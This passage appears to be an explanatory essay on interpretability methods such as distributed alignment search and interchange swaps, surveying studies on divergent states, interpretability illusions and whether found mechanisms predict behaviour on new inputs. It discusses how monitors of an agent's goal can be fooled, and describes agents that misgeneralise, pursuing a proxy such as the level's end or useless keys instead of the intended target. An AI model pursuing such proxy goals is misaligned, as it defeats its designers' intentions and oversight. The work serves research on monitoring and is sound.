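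Another example from Sutter and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because the high-level model is plausible. Llama can add two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do this using a variable for whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's value of that variable with the source's should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with the slightly extended map. Sutter and colleagues then erased the two coordinates identified using that map, and accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. So the network can add almost as well without the identified coordinates, although other parts of it may have compensated for their loss.

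They also varied the network's state across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. For the carry, the inputs differed along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The same plot would reveal the problem in the CoinRun example, because both of its screens lie in the region where the character runs.

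These checks are useful for any goal variable that DAS finds. They matter less for the eleven cheese-tracking channels in the maze network. No training procedure adjusted the map between those channels and the goal variable to produce the predicted actions, so the map itself is much less likely to be the source of the match.

### Comparing with a network or task that should fail

*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, includes a direct measure of what a map can achieve by itself. Of the methods they compared, only DAS trains on the network's outputs after a swap, which gives it an advantage that may be unrelated to the network's mechanism. They therefore gave each method a control task as well as the real one.

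In a task about gender, the right continuations might be "he" and "she". The control task keeps the same two groups of sentences but replaces the continuations with "dog" and "give". A language model is unlikely to have learned a connection between a subject's gender and these words, so if swaps can still produce them, the map must be making the connection. Arora and colleagues subtract the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one and call the difference selectivity.

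A researcher could do the same for CoinRun. The real task would require a jump when the source's target is on a ledge and a run when it is on the ground. The control could require a step left for the ledge and no movement for the ground. If DAS scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, the 95% is mostly weak evidence for a goal variable. Sutter and colleagues got a similar result with addition. The direction that distinguishes sums with a carry could also change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible account of carrying would predict.

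An untrained network with the same architecture is another possible baseline, but in the Pythia results its usefulness depends on the map. With a complex map, the untrained networks scored 100%, so no trained network could score higher, and the small trained ones scored lower. This shows that the map is too powerful for the test, but it doesn't show that the small trained models contain less of the algorithm than random weights do. With a rotation, the untrained networks scored low enough for the comparison to be useful.

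Neither baseline can distinguish the coin from the end of the level, because on ordinary levels the two models also get the same scores on the control task and on the untrained network.

### Testing the map on new names and new levels

The proof builds a lookup table for a fixed set of inputs and gives no guarantee about others, so the researcher can rule out a pure lookup table by requiring the map to work on inputs it wasn't trained on. But the researcher has to choose the new inputs carefully, because Sutter and colleagues measured most of their high scores, including those for untrained networks, on held-out examples.

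A powerful map can learn to detect the order of the names from the network's activations, rather than memorise its training examples, and then produce activations that lead to the right answer. The map would then be performing the task, and it could succeed on new sentences for the same reason that any trained classifier does.

When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, the IIA was low. The map had learned something that depended on the particular names. This test is much stricter than a random split, in which the same names appear in both the training and test sets. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction.

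For a maze agent, the researcher could train the map on mazes with cheese in some places and test it on mazes with cheese in others. A map that had memorised a response to each cheese position would fail. But failure would not prove that the network lacks the variable, because a map can overfit even when the network has it.

In CoinRun, new backgrounds and obstacles would test whether the map depends on details of particular levels, but only levels where the coin has been moved can help identify the goal. A map that performs the task by itself might pass even on those levels, so the researcher still needs the control task.

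### Several algorithms for one network

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation met the criteria. Several algorithms could be aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm could be aligned with different parts of it.

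Some of these duplicates are harmless, such as "both equalities" and the less detailed "left equality only", but others conflict, such as "go to the coin" and "go to the end".

Two papers from 2026 treat this lack of uniqueness as a feature of the theory. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the alignment map between a given network and high-level model is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each high-level variable is represented, so the alignment has to specify the location.

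This matters to anyone who wants to monitor or edit an agent's goal. Two sets of activations might both pass the test for representing the coin's position on every level tried, even though only one of them tracks the coin when it moves. Méloux and colleagues could find such alternatives by exhaustive search because their networks were small. In a network as large as the maze agent's, a researcher can only repeat the search from different starting points and compare the resulting maps on new levels.

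## Swaps that put a network into states it never reaches on its own

In the lookup-table proof, no real screen has the coordinates (7, 3), so the map can attach any action to them. Swaps with much simpler maps can also create states that no real input produces. Each part of a swapped state comes from a real run of the network, but the combination may be new. Training shaped the network's response to the states it normally reaches, and its response to other states may reveal little about how it normally works.

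### Two ordinary states that make a strange one

Suppose a layer has two activations, and every real input produces a point within 5 units of the origin. The source input produces (4, 3) and the base input produces (−3, 4), both 5 units away. If a researcher replaces the base's first activation with the source's, the result is (4, 4), which is about 5.66 units from the origin, so no real input produces it.

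Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swaps can take a network outside the states it reaches naturally, for almost any shape those states form. Swapping single activations is certain to keep the network within its natural states only if every combination of the activations' natural values is also a natural state. A disc-shaped set of states fails this condition, as does any set in which two activations are correlated. For DAS, the condition applies to the rotated coordinates.

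Replacing the whole layer would avoid new combinations. But if the rest of the network depends only on that layer, the network would produce its usual output for the source, and we would learn nothing about separate variables.

Grant and colleagues call a state outside the natural range "divergent". They looked for such states in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three common methods:

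- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, much as the cheese vector did in the maze network.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes activations in terms of a few features and then rebuilds them. The researchers replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones.
- Boundless DAS was the method used in the earlier experiment with two prices and an amount.

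Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance (EMD), roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another. Even two sets of natural states differ a little, so they used that difference as a baseline. The divergence was above the baseline for all three methods. They note that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong, since some divergence has no effect on what the network does.

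### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to a claim about a network's behaviour if it doesn't change the later layers' outputs. For example, if the next layer computes $h_1 - h_2$ and $2h_1 - 2h_2$, adding 1 to both activations changes neither result. But it changes what each activation contributes, so it could still mislead a researcher studying those contributions separately.

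Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues built a small example with four activations feeding three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its total input is positive, and the network answers "A" if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Two natural inputs belong to class A and two to class B. The researchers then used mean-difference patching to turn the B inputs into A:

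| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The second works through unit 1, which also produces the answer for a natural A input. A researcher who recorded only the answers would conclude that both patches had reproduced the network's way of recognising A.

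The same patch can also cause unexpected behavior only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third possible answer, C, and an extra number representing the context. With the context at 0.5, the first patched input still gives A. At 0.9 it gives C, although no natural input in the example gives C at that value. Ruling out such behavior would require testing every context, which is infeasible in practice.

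### Steering through a dormant pathway

In the CoinRun example with a diagonal direction, a swap made the character jump although the network ignored the coin. This is close to what Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. They distinguish disconnected directions in a network's activations, which vary between inputs but don't affect the output, from dormant directions, which could change the output but hardly vary between real inputs. If a researcher swaps along a mixture of the two, the variation in the disconnected part pushes the dormant part to a new value.

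Their toy network copies a number $x$ from input to output. Its three hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first activation is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Take a base of 1 and a source of 5, and swap along the direction halfway between the first two activations:

$$(1, 0, 1) \;\longrightarrow\; (3, 2, 1), \qquad 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

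The output is exactly what it would be if the researcher had replaced the third activation, which the swap left unchanged. But the second activation is 0 in every natural state.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, in the task of naming which of two people received an object. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, first in a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and then in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The score is the percentage by which a swap reduces the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output. Above 100%, the wrong name leads on average.

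| What the researchers replaced | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole layer slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the swap created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

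They found a similar pattern with facts. Swapping along a single direction could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that editing a fact by changing a layer's weights can work in nearly the same way. This may explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A researcher who changed an agent's target by editing a layer would need to be just as careful about concluding that the layer stores the goal.

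### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. A network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good explanation may involve a disconnected part.

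They support this with the toy network's third activation, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove its disconnected part, swapping a 5 into a base of 1 raises the output only to 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so the test would wrongly reject this activation.

This calculation is flawed because Wu and colleagues remove part of the direction and then use the shorter vector that remains without rescaling it. They note that Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and say that this would make the loss of effect larger. But with the rescaled vector, the swap formula gives 5, so no effect is lost. The "illusory" direction also gives 5 after rescaling. So the test doesn't reject the right answer, but it can't tell the two directions apart in this network, because the output is a single number and only one direction can affect it. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has 768 outputs,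 so the test can be informative there.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Swaps in feed-forward layers had an IIA of at most 4.2%, while the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They interpret such a low score as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the model's preference by almost half is a large effect for one component, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three such shifts would reverse that preference. The low IIA is less of a problem for the experiments on facts, where the swaps did change the model's answers.

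Both sides agree that the swaps have these effects, but they disagree about whether a direction found this way is part of the network's mechanism. The feed-forward layer might contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and a swap that changes only one would reveal both. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for any given layer. They think it unlikely in general because, by the same argument, every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate would contain cancelling signals, even layers with random weights. They also concede that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions depends on treating components such as layers as meaningful units. In the toy network, a different choice of axes makes the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one.

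They advise searching in places that all later computation has to pass through, such as the residual stream, and using more than the effect on the output to check what the direction does. But searching there doesn't prevent divergence. Grant and colleagues found divergent states in the residual stream with all three of their methods.

### Training the map to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS learns its map. Their Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss rewards a map for producing a realistic internal state. For each swap, the researcher finds natural inputs that already have the combination of variable values the swap is meant to create, and uses their activations, or an average of them, as a target. If $\hat h$ is the swapped state and $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the target, the loss is

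$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The researcher multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss.

In the 7-billion-parameter model that compared an amount with two prices, small weights reduced the EMD without reducing IIA. The ordinary data contained few suitable targets, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a new input for each swap.

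They also tested a version of the loss on artificial data with ten classes, in which two known features determined the class. Training on the output alone gave an EMD of 0.032 and an IIA of 0.997, while training on the CL loss alone gave 0.007 and 0.9988. Divergence fell by 78%, but IIA barely changed, so a researcher who reported only IIA would hardly have noticed the difference.

The benefit of the CL loss was clearer when a map trained on one group of classes was tested on another group with different spacing. The loss gave higher IIA on the new group. Across 30 trained maps, divergence during training, measured by EMD, accounted for 73% of the variation in these scores. IIA fell by about 0.34 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in EMD. This result comes from a small classifier and may not apply to an agent.

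Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee that the swap avoids hidden pathways. A target that is an average can also be unnatural. In their three-unit example, the average of the two A inputs gives a total of zero, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

### Goals that can steer an agent and goals that do

In slides for a talk, Grant and colleagues contrast the claim "we have found a computational pathway that does X" with the claim "we have found the computational pathway that does X". The same divergence can be harmless to one claim and pernicious to the other.

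A similar distinction applies to an agent's goals. A target is steerable if a researcher can make the agent seek it by changing the agent's activations, and operative if it drives the agent's behavior without intervention. The single-activation edit in the maze network shows that many squares are steerable targets, but the agent had no tendency to visit most of them before the edit.

One of Grant and colleagues' numerical examples shows how the two can come apart, if we read it as a simplified CoinRun network. The first two activations represent where the coin is, and the other two represent where the end of the level is. The character jumps if the score

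$$h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

is positive and runs along the ground if it is negative. On real screens $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so the coin has no effect.

| Situation | Activations | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: coin and end both on a ledge | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | Jump |
| Source: coin and end both on the ground | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 | Run |
| Base with only $h_2$ from the source | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 | Run |
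| Base with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 | Jump |

"Go to the coin" predicts that the character will run after either swap, because the source's coin is on the ground. The character does run when $h_2$ alone is swapped, so the coin is a steerable target. But a real screen with the coin on the ground and the end of the level on the ledge would produce the activations in the last row, and the character would jump towards the end, so the end of the level is the operative goal. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, but a swap can mislead in the same way if the cancellation is only approximate.

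### When the unusual combination is the test

The last two rows of the table both contain states that no training level produces, yet one of them gives the right answer about the agent's goal. Discarding every swap that takes the network outside its natural states would therefore discard a correct result.

An automatic filter would tend to remove these swaps. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) scores a state $a$ by its Mahalanobis distance from the natural states,

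$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is their average and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. It flags states with $D > 2$. If a flagged patch has at least 10% of the effect of the original difference between the inputs, the library classes it as pernicious.

Suppose the positions of the coin and the end each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. If both are one standard deviation above average, $D$ is about 1. If the coin is one standard deviation above average and the end is one below, $D$ is about 14. The filter would flag a swap that produced this second state, and would classify it as pernicious if it substantially changed the agent's action. But that swap best separates the two goals. The threshold also needs adjusting for larger layers, because a typical natural state has a $D$ of about 28 in a layer with 768 roughly normally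 distributed activations.

The CL loss has a related problem, because it can test the coin separately only with a target state from a screen where the coin and the end are apart. On every training screen with the coin in the right position, the end is there too, so the loss will favour a map that moves both together.

For a question about moved coins, a better approach is to also count as natural the states the network reaches on pictures with moved coins. In the table, such pictures would produce (3, 3, 1, 1) but never (1, 3, 1, 1), so the researcher would keep the swap of both coin activations and discard the swap of $h_2$ alone. The same pictures can supply the targets for the CL loss.

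These pictures already show which way the agent goes, but the swap can also help locate the variable that determines its direction. If the swapped state is close to the state that the edited picture produces and leads to the same action, the researcher has some evidence that the swap changed the right part of the network.

Sometimes nobody can make a suitable input, perhaps because it isn't clear how to change one feature without changing the other. Grant and colleagues suggest checking the later layers for units that a swap activates but natural inputs don't. This check would have caught unit 3 in their example. A swap that creates an unusual combination at its own layer can still pass, provided that the later layers process it with units they normally use. Those units could still be active in a combination that never normally occurs, so passing the check doesn't prove that the pathway is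 natural.

Another check is to remove the information instead of replacing it. In the simplified CoinRun network, setting both coin activations to 2 on every training screen would leave the character's actions unchanged. Setting both end activations to 0 would give every screen the same score, so the character could no longer tell when to jump. These results would be evidence that the end of the level is operative and the coin isn't, and the check needs no screens with a moved coin. But the researcher must know which activations represent which object, and in a larger network other components might compensate for the lost information.

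## Language models: whether a mechanism found by swaps predicts behaviour on new inputs

Even if a researcher has found the variable that drives a network's behaviour on the tested inputs, the network's designers still need to know what it will do on other inputs. The best evidence that swaps can help predict this comes from language models, although it concerns whether the models' answers are correct, not which goals they pursue.

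### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters five tasks:

- find the name that appears only once in a sentence
- judge whether a price lies between two others
- name the country that a city is in
- answer multiple-choice exam questions
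- pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from

Earlier research had proposed a high-level model for each task, though some are only partial. The model for exam questions covers how the network picks an option from the list, but not how it works out the law or the algebra. Huang and colleagues used DAS to find the main variables, training it only on questions that Llama had answered correctly. They then changed the prompts in ways that kept the task the same but made Llama less accurate, such as adding typos or using a different currency, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

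Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses the new question as the source of a swap. The researcher installs its value of the variable in several familiar questions and checks whether the answers change as the high-level model predicts. In the simplest case, where the variable alone determines the answer, each familiar question should now get the answer that Llama gave to the new one. With new question $x$ and familiar questions $b_1$ to $b_k$, the score is

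$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b_i \leftarrow x) = N(x)\,\big]$$

A low score suggests that Llama didn't answer the new question by its usual method, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

The second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the activations that DAS found. The classifier's confidence is the score. It should be low when the activations lie between those for two values, or far from those for any familiar question.

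The researchers compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. One is Llama's own confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its answer. The other is a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers, which reads the activations at the end of the prompt. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing earns 0.5. The table shows one change for each task, with the AUC before and after it:

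| Task and change | Llama's confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
| Exam questions: misleading extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
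| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.682 → 0.931 | 0.940 → 0.830 | 0.919 → 0.860 |

The confidence column gives the best of four versions in each setting, which favours that baseline, but counterfactual simulation was still the best method for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. The probe often did well on familiar prompts but failed on changed ones. When they rephrased the task with names, the probe's AUC fell to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Value probing was less reliable than counterfactual simulation, and scored only 0.603 on the cities task before any change.

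The researchers also varied the size of the change by taking both worked examples in the cities prompt from the same country, and they tried seven countries. With Vietnamese cities, Llama was right 89% of the time and the best confidence score had an AUC of 0.933. With cities in Suriname, these figures fell to 72% and 0.739. The AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 across all seven countries.

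This is good evidence that variables found by swaps can remain informative when the input changes. The result with Chinese names is especially encouraging, because Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps failed on unseen names. But the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and errors are usually rarer. After the change of currency, only 9% of Llama's answers were wrong. With an AUC of 0.86, a researcher could catch roughly 78% of the wrong answers while flagging 22% of the right ones. If 9% of all answers were wrong, only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong.

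### Mixed results with computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to models that write programs and then judge whether their own programs are correct. They used DAS to find the activations that control the verdict, and tried to predict when the verdict would be right.

When the programming language changed, both methods had an average AUC of 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.668 for a probe on all the activations and 0.643 for the model's confidence. The variable itself seems to matter, because probes on the same number of random directions did much worse. For the other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, neither method was significantly better than the best alternative.

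Both methods did worse when the type of problem changed. When trained on algorithm puzzles and tested on practical programming tasks, they did slightly worse than guessing for Qwen3-Coder. They did better when trained on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, but not much better than predictions based on the model's confidence.

The two methods' advantage on new languages came mainly from recognising the problems on which the model judges badly, rather than individual bad verdicts. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the two methods and the ordinary probe all had an AUC of about 0.62.

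The study also found that IIA was 0.91 to 0.95 in some layers of gpt-oss-20b, but value probing in those layers had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages. Two earlier layers gave better predictions despite a much lower IIA of 0.54 to 0.64. Huang and colleagues had found a milder version of this. In their results, IIA and AUC generally rose together, but some variables in early layers had a high IIA and predicted poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes such variables easily whether or not its final answer will be right.

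### Why an algorithm should carry over to new inputs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard explain why we should expect any connection between swaps and new behaviour. They take the permissive view that a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map makes the interventions work, because such a map gives a researcher control over the network. They know that, by Sutter and colleagues' proof, almost any network then implements almost any algorithm. They think it would be hard to demand more than such a map if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

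Researchers observe a small sample of a system's behaviour, but they almost always want to know what it will do in other situations or after further training. The tasks they care about are also open-ended. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that a good explanation has to help predict new cases, so it needs a more restricted map than implementation does.

They illustrate this with a child who can solve hierarchical equality problems made of shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should also be able to solve problems made of arrows. If the child fails, the variable that seemed to mean "same" means at most "sameness within some limited domain". For the algorithm to carry over, the child's mind has to convert the arrows into values of the variable it already uses. A network is more likely to make the equivalent conversion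 if the variable is part of how it naturally works than if only an elaborate map can find it.

They also argue from simplicity. People tend to describe a task with a short, general algorithm, and a learning system that generalises well may arrive at a similar one. So when a simple algorithm passes the swap tests, that is some reason to expect the network to keep using it on new inputs.

That argument is weaker for goals, because a proxy can be simpler than the intended goal. In CoinRun, "keep moving right" is at least as simple as "find the coin and go to it". A rule's simplicity is some reason to expect it to carry over to new levels, but the rule could be the proxy rather than the intended goal.

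### Two ways for a tested goal to fail

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against extending claims beyond the tested conditions. If changing some activations makes a language model refuse harmful requests, that supports a claim about the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the same change would work against new ways of tricking the model.

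For a goal, the step to new inputs needs two things to be true. The goal variable $G$ must hold the intended target on the new input, and the agent's action must still depend on $G$. If the first condition fails on a share $\epsilon_1$ of new inputs and the second on a share $\epsilon_2$, an otherwise competent agent pursues the intended target on at least

$$1 - \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$$

of them. An IIA measured on the old inputs doesn't tell us either share.

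In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids drawn in text, with letters for the agent and the goal square. Rotating the grids, reflecting them, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference to the model's performance. It seemed to be responding to the task itself and not to accidental features of particular grids.

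The researchers then added a key that had no use because there was no door. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another set of grids, two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues didn't use swaps to find out why, but we can imagine two explanations:

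- **The variable reads a proxy.** $G$ holds the position of any object that looks like a target. In grids without keys, that is always the goal square. When there is a key, $G$ sometimes holds the key's position, and the rest of the network heads there as usual.
- **Another mechanism takes over.** $G$ still holds the position of the goal square, but the network also has a routine for collecting keys. When a key is visible, that routine sometimes determines the move instead.

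Ordinary swaps between grids without keys would give both agents a perfect score. To tell them apart, a researcher can take a grid where the agent goes for the key and use it in two swaps with familiar grids, once as the source and once as the base:

| What has gone wrong | Key grid as source, familiar base | Key grid as base, familiar source |
|---|---|---|
| The variable reads a proxy | Agent goes to where the key was | Agent goes to the source's goal square |
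| Another mechanism takes over | Agent goes to the source's goal square | Agent still goes to the key |

The first swap shows what $G$ held in the key grid, because the familiar base has no key to trigger another routine. The second shows whether $G$ can still control the agent when a key is present. If the agent goes to the key's position both times, $G$ may have held that position in the key grid and also lost control of the agent. An incomplete alignment map could give the same result, so the researcher should first check that the swap works between two familiar grids.

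*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes a real case that resembles the second failure. A language model had learned to infer the direction of cause and effect from the results of interventions. When the prompt also contained purely observational records, the model relied on the correlations in them and largely stopped using that ability. Erasing the records immediately made the model use the ability again, as did replacing the activations at the records' positions in layers 2 and 3 with activations from a run without that information. A researcher who had tested only prompts without observational records could have identified the right mechanism and still made the wrong prediction for prompts that included them.

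The first failure is partly a matter of description. If $G$ holds the key's position, we could say the agent has the right goal but is mistaken about the goal's location, or that it has a broader goal than the designers intended. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we have more reason to call a state mistaken if the larger system treats the result as an error and tends to correct it. By that standard, an agent that picks up a useless key and then avoids the next one was probably mistaken, while one that collects every key probably has the broader goal.

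### Swaps on a language model that reasons before it acts

The two swaps in the table may not work on this agent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model in a similar grid, where it wrote out its reasoning before each move. They tried to change its move by editing activations at the last 12 tokens of that reasoning. Swapping a small set of directions from another decision never produced the intended move. Swapping all the activations at those tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

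Changing the written reasoning worked much better. Given the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the second decision's move and 0.13 to 0.17 to the first's. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct nearly always changed its preference, unless it was already very confident.

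The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. By the last 12 tokens, much of the earlier text may have supported that move, and the model could still read that text after the swap. This could explain why the swaps had so little effect. Okcu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the places and edits they tested, and a better-chosen location might work. They also used only one grid layout, so the goal square never moved and the experiment couldn't have found a variable for its position.

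For agents like this one, the alignment map may have to cover the reasoning text as well as the activations at one place. Otherwise, the old target can remain in the text after the swap and still affect what the agent does. A researcher could mistake this for another mechanism taking over, or conclude that the agent has no goal variable.

### Right answers and pursued goals

Predicting whether an answer is right is easier in one respect than predicting a goal, because the answer can only be right or wrong. An agent can miss the coin for several reasons, and correctly predicting the miss doesn't show which reason applies.

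The more serious difference is the kind of error the methods detect. In its simplest form, counterfactual simulation compares the result of each swap with the network's own answer, not the correct one. If the variable holds a clear but wrong value and the network uses it, the swap results will match the network's answer and the score will be high. The method therefore detects wrong answers only to the extent that they come from a mechanism that has broken down or given an unclear result.

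An agent that misgeneralises its goal still acts competently, so the mechanism that controls it may be working perfectly. Suppose that a CoinRun agent always heads for the end of the level, and its goal variable represents the end equally clearly wherever the coin is. Counterfactual simulation would give the same score on levels where the agent collects the coin and levels where it runs past. Its AUC for predicting whether the agent collects the coin would be 0.5, even though it had found exactly the variable that controls the agent. Similarly, in the layers of gpt-oss-20b with a high IIA and poor predictions, the variable might control right and wrong verdicts equally well.

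To avoid confusion about the task, Huang and colleagues also defined it explicitly in their prompts. They kept only prompts that produced invalid outputs less than 10% of the time and left out the remaining invalid outputs, which typically came from misunderstandings or failures to follow instructions. These choices make sense for a study of correctness, but they tend to exclude cases where the model carries out a different task from the intended one, which are the closest thing in these experiments to an agent with the wrong goal. Changing dollars to another currency also leaves only one sensible task, unlike moving the coin, which separates two tasks that used to be the same.

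These results therefore support the second condition better than the first. They give some reason to expect a variable that controls behaviour on familiar inputs to still control it after superficial changes to those inputs, although the experiments with code show that this varies between models. They give little reason to expect the variable to still hold the intended target on inputs where the target and its proxy differ.

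Counterfactual simulation could still be useful for agents if researchers recorded more than a score. With a new level as the source and a familiar level as the base, the direction in which the agent moves is evidence of which target the variable held, provided the two levels form a discriminating pair. A low score on new levels would also be a warning that the agent may no longer be using the mechanism found in the old ones. A high score would be reassuring only if the researchers had checked which target the variable held.
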